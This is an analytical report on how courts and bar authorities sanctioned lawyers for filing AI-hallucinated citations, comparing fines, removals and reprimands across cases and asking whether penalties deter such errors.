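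Butler Snow avoided a penalty partly because of the type of motion involved. Under Rule 11, a firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances, so the firm would have had a harder time avoiding a penalty if the same citations had appeared in a motion to dismiss, for example.

Manasco could also have given more weight to the firm's ordinary practices. The firm had no policy on whose names could appear on a filing, and practice group leaders did not need permission to use AI. The written policy was sound, but in Lunsford's group, a partner who ignored it could submit a citation to the court without anyone else checking it. The firm promised to require a check before every future filing.

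### The case against fines

Manasco reviewed earlier cases where judges had fined lawyers between $500 and $5,000 for AI errors. If fines and embarrassment worked, she wrote, "there would not be so many cases to cite". She also thought a fine did not reflect the seriousness of inventing law and had little effect on a lawyer whose client kept hiring him. At the hearing, a representative of Alabama's attorney general had said that Lunsford remained the office's "counsel of choice".

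The number of cases is weak evidence on its own, because lawyers were also using AI more, and nobody knows how many fake citations the fines prevented. Two of the fines on her list dated from 13 and 20 May 2025, after Butler Snow had filed both motions, so they could not have deterred Reeves. Her point about the client is stronger, since a few thousand dollars matters little to lawyers with a steady supply of work from a state government.

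Removal did not solve that problem either. In August 2025, the prison department presented legislators with a new $200,000 contract for Lunsford to work on other cases, according to Alabama Daily News' *Lawmaker questions AG's office for prison lawsuits resolution plan*. One senator suggested holding the contract until the state had explained its strategy for prison lawsuits (Alabama Political Reporter, 2025).

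Real cases supported the same legal points, but Manasco did not accept that as a reason to reduce the penalty. She wrote that the lawyers had been lucky, and that a lighter penalty would encourage others to use unchecked AI whenever they were already confident about the law. Reeves had done that because he thought the legal statements were correct and wanted citations for them.

She considered suspending the three lawyers from practice in her district but decided this was unnecessary because the Morgan Lewis review came back clean. She also weighed their remorse in their favor.

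### What removal costs the client

Dunn had not known about the citations, and Manasco did not sanction him. She acknowledged that removing a lawyer often causes a client substantial hardship, but she found none here. The attorney general's office had lawyers ready to take over, some of whom already represented other defendants in the case. She paused the lawsuit for thirty days so they could prepare.

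Few clients have a replacement team already working on their case. Most would have to find a new lawyer and might have to pay for the time that lawyer spent learning the file. Those who could not find one might have to represent themselves. When the Sixth Circuit replaced Howe in *Farris*, the briefing had to start again. In 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from a dispute over legal fees after both sides had filed briefs with AI errors, so both sides needed new lawyers, according to Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs*.

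The pause also delayed the case for Johnson, whose lawyers had exposed the false citations. Manasco listed their wasted time among the harms and wrote that one purpose of inherent authority is to compensate the innocent side, but she did not order anyone to pay them. Butler Snow promised not to charge Alabama for the motions or the investigation, but that did not help Johnson. Manasco could have combined removal with an award of legal fees for the time his lawyers had spent on the citations.

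Removal is also hard to adjust to each lawyer's share of the blame. A judge can fine the lawyer who used the chatbot more than the one who failed to check the citations, but can't partly remove either one from the case. Manasco gave Reeves and Cranford the same penalties, although only Reeves had used ChatGPT and ignored the firm's warnings about it.

Removal is also less useful near the end of a case. The *Whiting* panel could have removed Irion and Egli from the appeals, as another panel did with Howe three weeks later, but this would have accomplished little because Bush decided the appeals the same day as the sanctions.

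### Publicity for large firms and solo lawyers

Manasco gave Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford ten days to send her order to every lawyer at Butler Snow, and to the client, opposing lawyers and judge in each of their pending cases. She also had the clerk submit it for publication in the Federal Supplement. The requirement to send copies also covered cases outside Alabama. The Baltimore Banner reported that Maryland had hired Reeves and Lunsford to defend conditions at a Baltimore jail.

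This kind of publicity requires a busy partner to notify more people than a solo lawyer with a few clients. But a solo lawyer's whole business depends on their own reputation, while a large firm has other lawyers to reassure clients and take over the work. The sanctioned lawyer at a large firm can still suffer. By May 2026 Butler Snow's website no longer listed Reeves, according to The Law Reporters' *Lawyer Faces Fresh Reprimand Over AI 'Hallucination' Filings as Fallout Widens* (2026), which did not say why he had left.

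A large firm's clearest advantage is money. Few solo lawyers could afford the team needed for the review that helped the three lawyers avoid suspension. Another large firm, Gordon Rees, repaid more than $55,000 in legal fees before a hearing on false citations in an Alabama bankruptcy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations*. In November 2025, the judge in that case gave the lawyer penalties much like Manasco's, including a published reprimand and an order to send the opinion to clients, opponents and judges within thirty days.

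In May 2026 another judge in Manasco's district suspended a solo practitioner, H. Gregory Harp, for six months. Mealey's *Lawyer Suspended; Court 'Deeply Troubled' By Conduct In Wake Of AI Questions* (2026) reported that the judge also removed him from the case. Harp had deleted his ChatGPT account to hide his use of it, according to Law360's *Ala. Atty Suspended Over 'Atrocious' Bid To Cover Up AI Use* (2026), whereas Reeves had admitted what he did, so Harp's suspension does not show that judges treat solo lawyers more harshly.

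### Bar discipline after the order

There are no public reports that any of the three lawyers appealed. Reeves reported the order to the bar in every state where he had a license, and four states disciplined him.

| Date | State | Discipline |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2025 | Texas | Public reprimand, by agreement |
| 15 December 2025 | Tennessee | Public censure |
| 6 March 2026 | Alabama | Public reprimand |
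| 27 May 2026 | Oklahoma | Public reprimand |

None of these penalties stopped Reeves from practicing. The Tennessee Board of Professional Responsibility's *Madison County (Alabama) Lawyer Censured* (2025) describes a censure as a warning that does not affect a lawyer's license. The Alabama State Bar's *Board of Bar Commission Minutes* (2026) record Reeves's reprimand but do not name Cranford or Lunsford, and no public discipline of either has been reported. If neither was publicly disciplined, the bar authorities, unlike Manasco, focused their blame on the lawyer who had used the chatbot.

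They also disagreed about which duties Reeves had broken. Tennessee cited diligence, delay and misconduct, but not candor. Alabama found that he had broken the candor rule that Manasco had hesitated to apply. In *State of Oklahoma, ex rel., Oklahoma Bar Association v. Matthew Brett Reeves* (2026), the Oklahoma Supreme Court adopted Manasco's view of what a sanction should achieve and went further than she had on candor. Reeves argued that he had not known the citations were false, but the court answered that a lawyer who knowingly uses AI to produce citations, and knowingly files them unchecked, has knowingly made a false statement.

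That reading stretches the word "knowingly", which Oklahoma's rules define as actual knowledge of the fact in question. Reeves knew he had not checked the cases, which is not the same as knowing they did not exist. The court's better argument was that judges may infer knowledge from the circumstances, and that a lawyer cannot avoid the rule by "turning a blind eye". Even on the court's broad reading, the rule would not clearly cover Cranford or Lunsford, because neither knew the citations had come from AI.

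## How the penalties compare and whether they deter

Bush and Manasco both reasoned that small fines could not be working because courts kept catching lawyers with fake citations. Testing that inference requires knowing how many cases there are, what the lawyers paid and why the number of cases changes. Most published counts come from a database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started in April 2025.

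### The count

Charlotin noticed how little data there was on hallucinations while teaching about the limits of language models in law. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026. The totals for June and December 2025 come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the total for May 2026 from Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, and the total for October from Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data.

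| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

The last average may be a little low, because Robert probably got the total some days before publishing it.

These dates show when Charlotin listed the cases, not when courts decided them. Vaquill AI sorted by year the US decisions that involve a lawyer and counted 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by 12 October 2026.

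Of the 1,492 US cases in October, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. A few involved others, such as expert witnesses and judges.

The United States accounts for about two thirds of the cases in the database, and the rest come from dozens of other countries. Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is especially good because court information is easier to get there, so the database probably overstates the American share of the problem. Matthew Lee, an English barrister, keeps a separate tracker for the United Kingdom, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

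### How a case gets into the database

Charlotin finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. He includes a decision if the court discussed AI use more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough. He makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, and calls this a judgment call. Including a case like *Whiting*, where the court did not decide whether the lawyers had used AI, depends on that kind of judgment.

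The total includes warnings and show cause orders, so it overstates the number of sanctions. Vaquill AI found that only 116 of the 587 US lawyer cases are marked as involving a professional sanction.

Charlotin's count of fake citations is also incomplete. It includes a citation only if someone notices it, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. It misses cases where a lawyer quietly corrects a brief or the parties settle before anyone checks it.

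The relevant error rate would be the share of AI-assisted briefs that contain a false citation, but no court collects that figure. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, compares 955 documented American cases with the roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. That rate isn't useful because many lawsuits end without a substantial brief, many briefs are written without AI, and nobody has checked most of the others.

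Charlotin thinks the number of cases is small, "all things considered". That is reasonable if he means documented cases, but his data cannot show how many false citations went unnoticed.

The database also has little information about which tools caused the errors. Vaquill AI found that only 117 of the US lawyer cases name a tool. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) likewise reported that offending filers most often used chatbots. Because most decisions don't name a tool, we can't tell from these numbers which tool is safer.

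### Penalties from 2023 to 2026

Most of the details below on *Wadsworth*, *Noland* and *Couvrette* come from Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker*, which covers 19 American matters in which courts penalized lawyers. Vaquill read the court's own order or opinion for nearly all of the outcomes it lists. Law360 reported the two rulings from autumn 2026 in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* and *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

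| Case | Court and date | False material and response | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Federal court, New York, June 2023 | Six invented opinions, which the lawyers defended | $5,000, shared by two lawyers and their firm |
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* | Federal court, Wyoming, February 2025 | Eight invented cases; prompt withdrawal and candor | $3,000 and removal for the drafter; $1,000 for each of two signers |
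| *ByoPlanet v. Johansson* | Federal court, Florida, 2025 | Invented cases | Dismissal; $85,567.75 in legal fees |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* | Federal court, Alabama, July 2025 | Five false citations; prompt admission | Reprimand, removal and bar referral for three lawyers |
| *Noland v. Land of the Free* | State appeals court, California, September 2025 | 21 invented quotations in one brief and more in another; admission at argument | $10,000; opinion sent to the state bar |
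| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | Federal court, Oregon, December 2025 | 15 invented cases, plus invented quotations; a partial correction that the court called a "coverup" | $110,204.38, mostly legal fees; dismissal |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* | Fifth Circuit, February 2026 | 21 errors; misleading answers | $2,500 |
| *Whiting v. City of Athens* | Sixth Circuit, March 2026 | 25 errors in five briefs; refusal to answer | $15,000 for each of two lawyers; legal fees; double costs; referral |
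| *United States v. Farris* | Sixth Circuit, April 2026 | Three invented quotations and two misstated decisions; prompt admission | Removal; no pay for the appeal; referral |
| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* | Federal court, Mississippi, June 2026 | Six invented cases in briefs from both sides; admissions | Removal of all four lawyers; fines of $1,000 to $3,500; two-year bar for two of them |
| Case not named in Law360's summary | Federal court, Delaware, autumn 2026 | AI-generated authorities; local lawyer took responsibility | $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers, none on the local one |
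| Probably *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* | Federal court, New York, autumn 2026 | False citations in several filings; improbable explanations | Nearly $39,000 to opposing lawyers, after a default judgment against the client |

The lawyer in *Noland* wrote his own drafts, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and ran the results through other AI programs to look for errors. He did not read the enhanced versions before filing them. Of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief, 21 were invented.

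The other side in *Noland* got no legal fees because its lawyers had not reported the false citations and apparently had not noticed them until the court raised the problem. This gives opposing lawyers a reason to check citations. So does the New York order, under which the nearly $39,000 went to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use. The judge noted that the sanctioned lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect from him directly.

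That lawyer is probably Steven Feldman, a solo practitioner. Judge Katherine Polk Failla wrote in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd. v. Affable Avenue LLC* that he represented one of several online sellers sued by a toy company, and that the trouble began with a brief he filed in June 2025. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* reported that he filed documents with nonexistent cases or misattributed quotations three times. Failla entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a ruling on whether the toy company's claims were true. That harmed the client much more than anything in *Whiting*, where Bush decided the appeals on their merits.

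### The Mississippi order against both sides

*Withers v. City of Aberdeen* began as a dispute over legal fees a Louisiana lawyer said the city owed him. In late 2025 both sides filed briefs that cited invented cases, and Judge Sharion Aycock noticed when she could not find them. Kathleen Wilson, who represented the plaintiff, drafted her brief with a program called First Drafts. Kathryn Williams, who represented the city, used research software built for the states where her Texas firm usually worked, which did not include Mississippi. All four lawyers in the case apologized at a hearing on 20 January 2026.

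In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, Judge Aycock found that Wilson and Williams had acted in bad faith. She wrote that relying on unchecked AI output was enough by itself to support that finding. This is a looser standard than the Sixth Circuit's, which also requires an improper motive. But she also supported the finding with other reasons. She did not believe Wilson's claim not to have known what a hallucinated case was, and Williams had ignored her own firm's rule that lawyers must verify the software's results.

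Williams had also asked to miss the original hearing because of a conflicting court appearance in New Jersey. The judge there had postponed that appearance two days before Aycock scheduled her own hearing. Aycock did not count this against Williams when setting the penalty, because she had first raised it at the hearing.

The two local lawyers, Shauncey Ridgeway and Mark McClinton, had let their out-of-state colleagues sign for them and had not checked the citations. Aycock found them careless but not in bad faith, fined each $1,000 and removed them too. Courts can penalize similar conduct differently. In Delaware, a magistrate judge spared a local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility for its errors. Ridgeway and McClinton had also accepted responsibility, and both had reported themselves to the state bar.

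Aycock canceled the March trial and gave the clients until 7 August to find new lawyers. The plaintiff could also represent himself, but if he did neither, she would dismiss his case.

### Where $15,000 falls

Vaquill AI found a dollar amount for only 158 of the 587 US lawyer cases. The median was $3,000, and 69 of the amounts were $5,000 or more. The $15,000 fine on each lawyer in *Whiting* was five times the median, even though some of the other amounts include legal fees.

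On the company's list of 19 matters, only one lawyer had to pay a court more than $15,000, a $15,500 penalty in *Couvrette*. Irion's and Egli's fines add up to $30,000, the largest sum payable to a court in any matter on the list.

Counting legal fees changes how the penalties rank. Fees made up about 86% of the $110,204.38 in *Couvrette*, the largest amount in the database for any US case as of October 2026. *ByoPlanet* came next, with $85,567.75 in fees. If Dinsmore was right that the *Whiting* sanctions came to more than $100,000, *Whiting* would rank above *ByoPlanet* and close to *Couvrette*. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that a lawyer in Ontario had to pay that amount to the provincial regulator, and that an expert called it the highest such figure in Canada.

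The *Couvrette* judge set the penalty at $500 for each of 15 invented cases and $1,000 for each of eight invented quotations. An Oregon state appeals court appears to use the same rates. In *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission* (2026), those rates would have produced a fine of at least $16,500 for 15 invented cases and nine invented quotations. The court reduced it to $10,000, partly because the lawyer had explained himself and adopted new procedures.

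Applying Oregon's per-error fines to other cases shows how far courts differ. Hersh's 16 false quotations in *Fletcher* would have cost her $16,000 instead of $2,500. Irion and Egli cited two nonexistent authorities and about a dozen invented quotations, so they would have owed roughly $13,000 between them, less than half of what Bush imposed. Fixed amounts make fines predictable, but they don't account for defiance, which Bush weighed heavily. Oregon's list also has no fine for misdescribing a real case, although that can mislead a judge more than an invented quotation that states the rule correctly.

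### What goes with a heavier penalty

The largest totals come from courts that made lawyers pay the other side's fees. These totals depend on how badly the lawyer behaved, how much work the opponent did, and whether the court had the power to order payment.

The penalty also depends on the lawyer's role. In *Wadsworth* and *Withers*, the people who drafted the filings paid more than those who had only signed them. The drafter in *Wadsworth* had used his firm's own AI platform, and eight of the nine cases he cited did not exist.

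Courts tend to penalize repeat offenders more heavily. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a Colorado federal judge ordered a lawyer and his firm to pay $3,000 in July 2025 for a filing with nearly thirty defective citations. In May 2026 the judge ordered them to pay another $5,000 for a filing that had far fewer errors but presented a trial court decision as one from an appeals court.

The effect of candor is harder to assess. Many judges say that it lowers penalties. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, was especially clear in *Lnu v. Blanche* in June 2026, writing that an early disclosure and apology might have led to lesser sanctions for two immigration lawyers. It fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practice before the court for six months. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* also reported the suspensions. According to Vaquill AI, one of the lawyers had told the judges three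 times that AI "was not used" before conceding that it might have been.

Across courts, though, candor does not predict the size of a fine very well. The lawyer in *Noland* admitted what he had done and paid $10,000. Hersh gave misleading answers and paid $2,500. Wilson and Williams admitted using AI and paid about as much as Hersh, but they also lost the right to appear in the district for two years. Candor may well reduce the penalty any one judge imposes, but differences between judges could hide that effect in comparisons across courts.

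A refusal to apologize often comes with other problems. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* describes a lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 hallucinations, so his attitude cannot account for the whole penalty. In Massachusetts, a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of his opponents' costs over three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. No known study has measured the effect of candor, which would require comparing lawyers with similar errors and records before similar judges.

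### Whether smaller fines have failed

Bush wrote that smaller fines "have plainly been inadequate" and cited the continuing stream of cases as proof. The number of documented cases is the product of several things:

cases = AI-assisted filings × share with a false citation left in × share that someone catches × share that lead to a decision Charlotin finds.

Fines are meant to reduce the share of AI-assisted filings that contain false citations. Suppose they cut that share in half while the number of AI-assisted filings tripled and courts became twice as good at catching errors. The number of known cases would still triple, even though the fines had worked. The case count alone therefore can't show how well fines work, or whether they work at all.

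AI use among lawyers has almost certainly grown, but no court counts the filings that lawyers draft with it. Detection has probably improved too, since judges and opponents now know what to look for. eDiscovery Today doubted that better detection explained the rise in fake citations, because it should also have turned up a batch of older cases from 2023 and 2024. But judges and opponents catch most fake citations while a case is under way, when they have a reason to look up the authorities. Few people recheck briefs in closed cases, so better detection now would not reveal many old errors.

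The timing also weakens Bush's argument. Courts had dealt with only 18 documented US cases involving lawyers by the end of 2024, so lawyers had few fines to learn from when the number of cases jumped in 2025. *Mata* was widely publicized, but a lawyer who had heard of it might have seen a risk in relying on ChatGPT, which can invent whole cases, but not in trusting a legal research product. Most of the people in the US database also had no lawyer, and fines on lawyers are not aimed at them.

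Repeat offenders provide better evidence for his view. The lawyer in *Coomer* paid a fine and made another citation error within a year. The judge doubted that the second error was purely human but did not establish that AI had caused it. Wilson filed two documents with invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy case on 16 and 18 March 2026, two months after apologizing to Aycock. Embarrassment and the threat of a penalty did not stop her, but neither court had sanctioned her by then, so her case does not show that a fine would have failed. Nobody has published the share of sanctioned lawyers who reoffend, and those who do get more attention than those who don't.

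### The decline in 2026

Robert reported that Charlotin's newer count fell from 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026 to 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 logged so far for the fourth. The decline suggests that fines had some effect or that something else changed.

Part of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years in his total. The database listed 690 cases on 16 December 2025. Courts cannot have decided many of the other 254 in the last two weeks of that year, so he must have found most of them later. If he finds 25% more decisions for the third quarter of 2026, its count will rise to 470 and the decline from the first quarter will disappear. He may make fewer late additions this time, because the database was only eight months old at the end of 2025 and he now has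 more help from readers.

Charlotin credits most of the decline to better AI models and tools. A Stanford study supports this explanation. It found that the newest models almost never cite works that do not exist, according to Vladimir Gubailovsky's Russian-language report for TechInsider. Liu and colleagues found a less steady trend in legal drafting, where GPT-5.1 produced more false citations than a version from mid-2024.

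The number of documented cases could also fall because errors have become harder to catch. Calvert (2026) warned in *A Ceaseless Struggle* that AI tools produce false claims and quotations that are hard to discover. Judges may also write fewer opinions about fake citations as such citations become routine.

Heavier penalties are another possible cause. *Johnson v. Dunn* came in July 2025 and *Whiting* in March 2026, so some lawyers had time to hear about them. But the second quarter, which followed *Whiting*, had only 27 fewer cases than the first.

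### What could separate the causes

No known study separates the effects of more AI use, better detection and weak deterrence. Liu and colleagues came closest to isolating one part of the problem, because their drafting test measured only changes in the models. But they did not observe how often lawyers check the results.

Data that Charlotin already publishes could partially test whether sanctions deter. Better models should reduce errors by both lawyers and people representing themselves, while fines and bar discipline should mainly affect lawyers. If cases involving lawyers fell faster than those involving self-represented people after a widely reported sanction, that would suggest deterrence. The comparison would be imperfect because lawyers may switch to better tools sooner.

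An audit of a random sample of briefs from each year would be stronger evidence. Researchers could check every citation, whether or not anyone had complained. Briefs from before 2022 would show how often lawyers made such errors without chatbots. The sample would have to be large. If 1% of briefs contained a false citation, detecting a fall to 0.5% would take about 4,700 briefs from each period. Along with the audit, a confidential survey about AI use would show whether the errors had changed because more lawyers used AI or because they checked its output better.

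Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes Oliver Roberts's proposal to require courts to report AI-related sanctions to their central administrative office. This would produce a more complete count of penalties, which researchers could use to see whether fined lawyers reoffend less often than those who were only warned. The count would still miss false citations that nobody caught.

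Until then, the case for larger fines rests on reasoning about incentives. At the $229 an hour that McDonough approved for the city's lawyers, two hours of checking citations cost $458. A lawyer who cared only about money would skip the check unless the chance of a $3,000 fine was above 15%. With a $15,000 fine, that threshold drops to about 3%. Lawyers also fear for their reputations and clients, so they should be willing to check even when a fine is less likely than that. But a larger fine won't influence a lawyer who believes the citations are correct, as several of the sanctioned lawyers apparently did.

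Bush's claim that smaller fines are inadequate may therefore be true, but the stream of cases does not establish it.

### Certificates, ethics opinions and discipline

Courts have tried to prevent errors as well as punish them. The Fifth Circuit decided against a special certificate for AI use, but other courts have added rules about checking. The federal court in eastern Texas, for example, tells lawyers who use generative AI to verify what it produces. This reminder does not always work. In *Gauthier v. Goodyear* (2024), the same court fined a lawyer $2,000 for a filing drafted with Anthropic's Claude that cited two nonexistent cases. In *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit required the lawyers' firm to certify its AI use and citation checks for two years, which limits the paperwork to a firm with a known problem.

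A rule about citations may be more useful than a rule about AI. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule, apparently Florida's, that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". That rule would cover the errors in *Whiting* whether or not a chatbot had written them.

Judge David Horan, a federal magistrate judge in Dallas, issued a standing order in May 2025 that applied to lawyers and people representing themselves. According to Above the Law's *The Real Error Is Human* (2025), he accepted that AI can be very useful but pointed out that a fake brief takes one click to create, while the opponent and the court must check every citation. This imbalance is a good argument for making the filer pay the opponent's costs.

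The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, explains how existing ethics rules apply to generative AI. Under those rules, lawyers must understand the tools they use or rely on someone who does, review the output that goes into a filing, and supervise others' use. The opinion is guidance and imposes no penalties. It allows the amount of checking to vary with the tool and the task, whereas the court in *Noland* wanted lawyers to read every authority they cite.

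There is no good evidence on whether any of these measures reduces errors. Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn observed in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite standing orders, ethics opinions and training. As with fines, this does not show that the measures had no effect. *Withers* does show that they can fail, since Williams had attended training sessions on AI and her firm had a sound policy, while Wilson had neither the training nor such a policy.

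A suspension, unlike a fine, keeps a lawyer from filing more briefs while it lasts. In 2023 a Colorado disciplinary judge suspended Zachariah Crabill for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. Crabill had learned before a hearing that his citations from ChatGPT were fake, told nobody, and then blamed an intern. But bar discipline can be slow, and it often ends in a reprimand, as it did for Reeves in four states.

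### Checking citations automatically

Checking citations when a brief is filed would not depend on whether lawyers fear punishment. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* notes that hallucinations are increasing among both lawyers and people representing themselves, and considers having software do some of the checking for courts. A filing system could return a brief that cites a nonexistent case before a judge or an opponent spent time on it.

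Simple software would have caught every invented case in *Withers* and *Wadsworth*, but it would have done less in *Whiting*. Looking up each reference would have flagged 3 of the 25 entries in the briefs, and searching the real cases for the quoted words would have flagged another 10. The other 12 concern descriptions of cases, the record and the parties' own briefs. Checking those requires a person or a more capable AI system, and the system Liu and colleagues tested raised more false alarms than correct ones.

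Shay Elbaum has proposed a simpler measure, also described by Lawyer Ex Machina, that would require filers to attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite. Egli could not have attached a real copy of *Berg*. The rule would need to specify copies from a recognized source, as the *Whiting* show cause order did. It would not have stopped most of Irion's errors, because he attributed invented quotations to published cases.

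Some of those who supply the evidence have a commercial interest in it. Charlotin has developed a citation checker, and Vaquill AI sells legal data to companies that build such tools. Their counts are still useful because the decisions they counted are public.

### Errors by judges

Judges have made the same mistake. Two federal judges, Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, withdrew orders in the summer of 2025 after lawyers pointed out errors. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, criticized both for publishing faulty rulings, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

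In letters made public that October, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service. Both said the drafts had gone out without their chambers' usual review. An error in a court order can do more harm than one in a brief, because the parties must obey the order and other courts may rely on it.

Neither judge paid a fine, but both changed how their chambers work. Neals adopted a written policy on AI, and Wingate required that a second clerk review every draft and that staff attach printed copies of the cases it cites.
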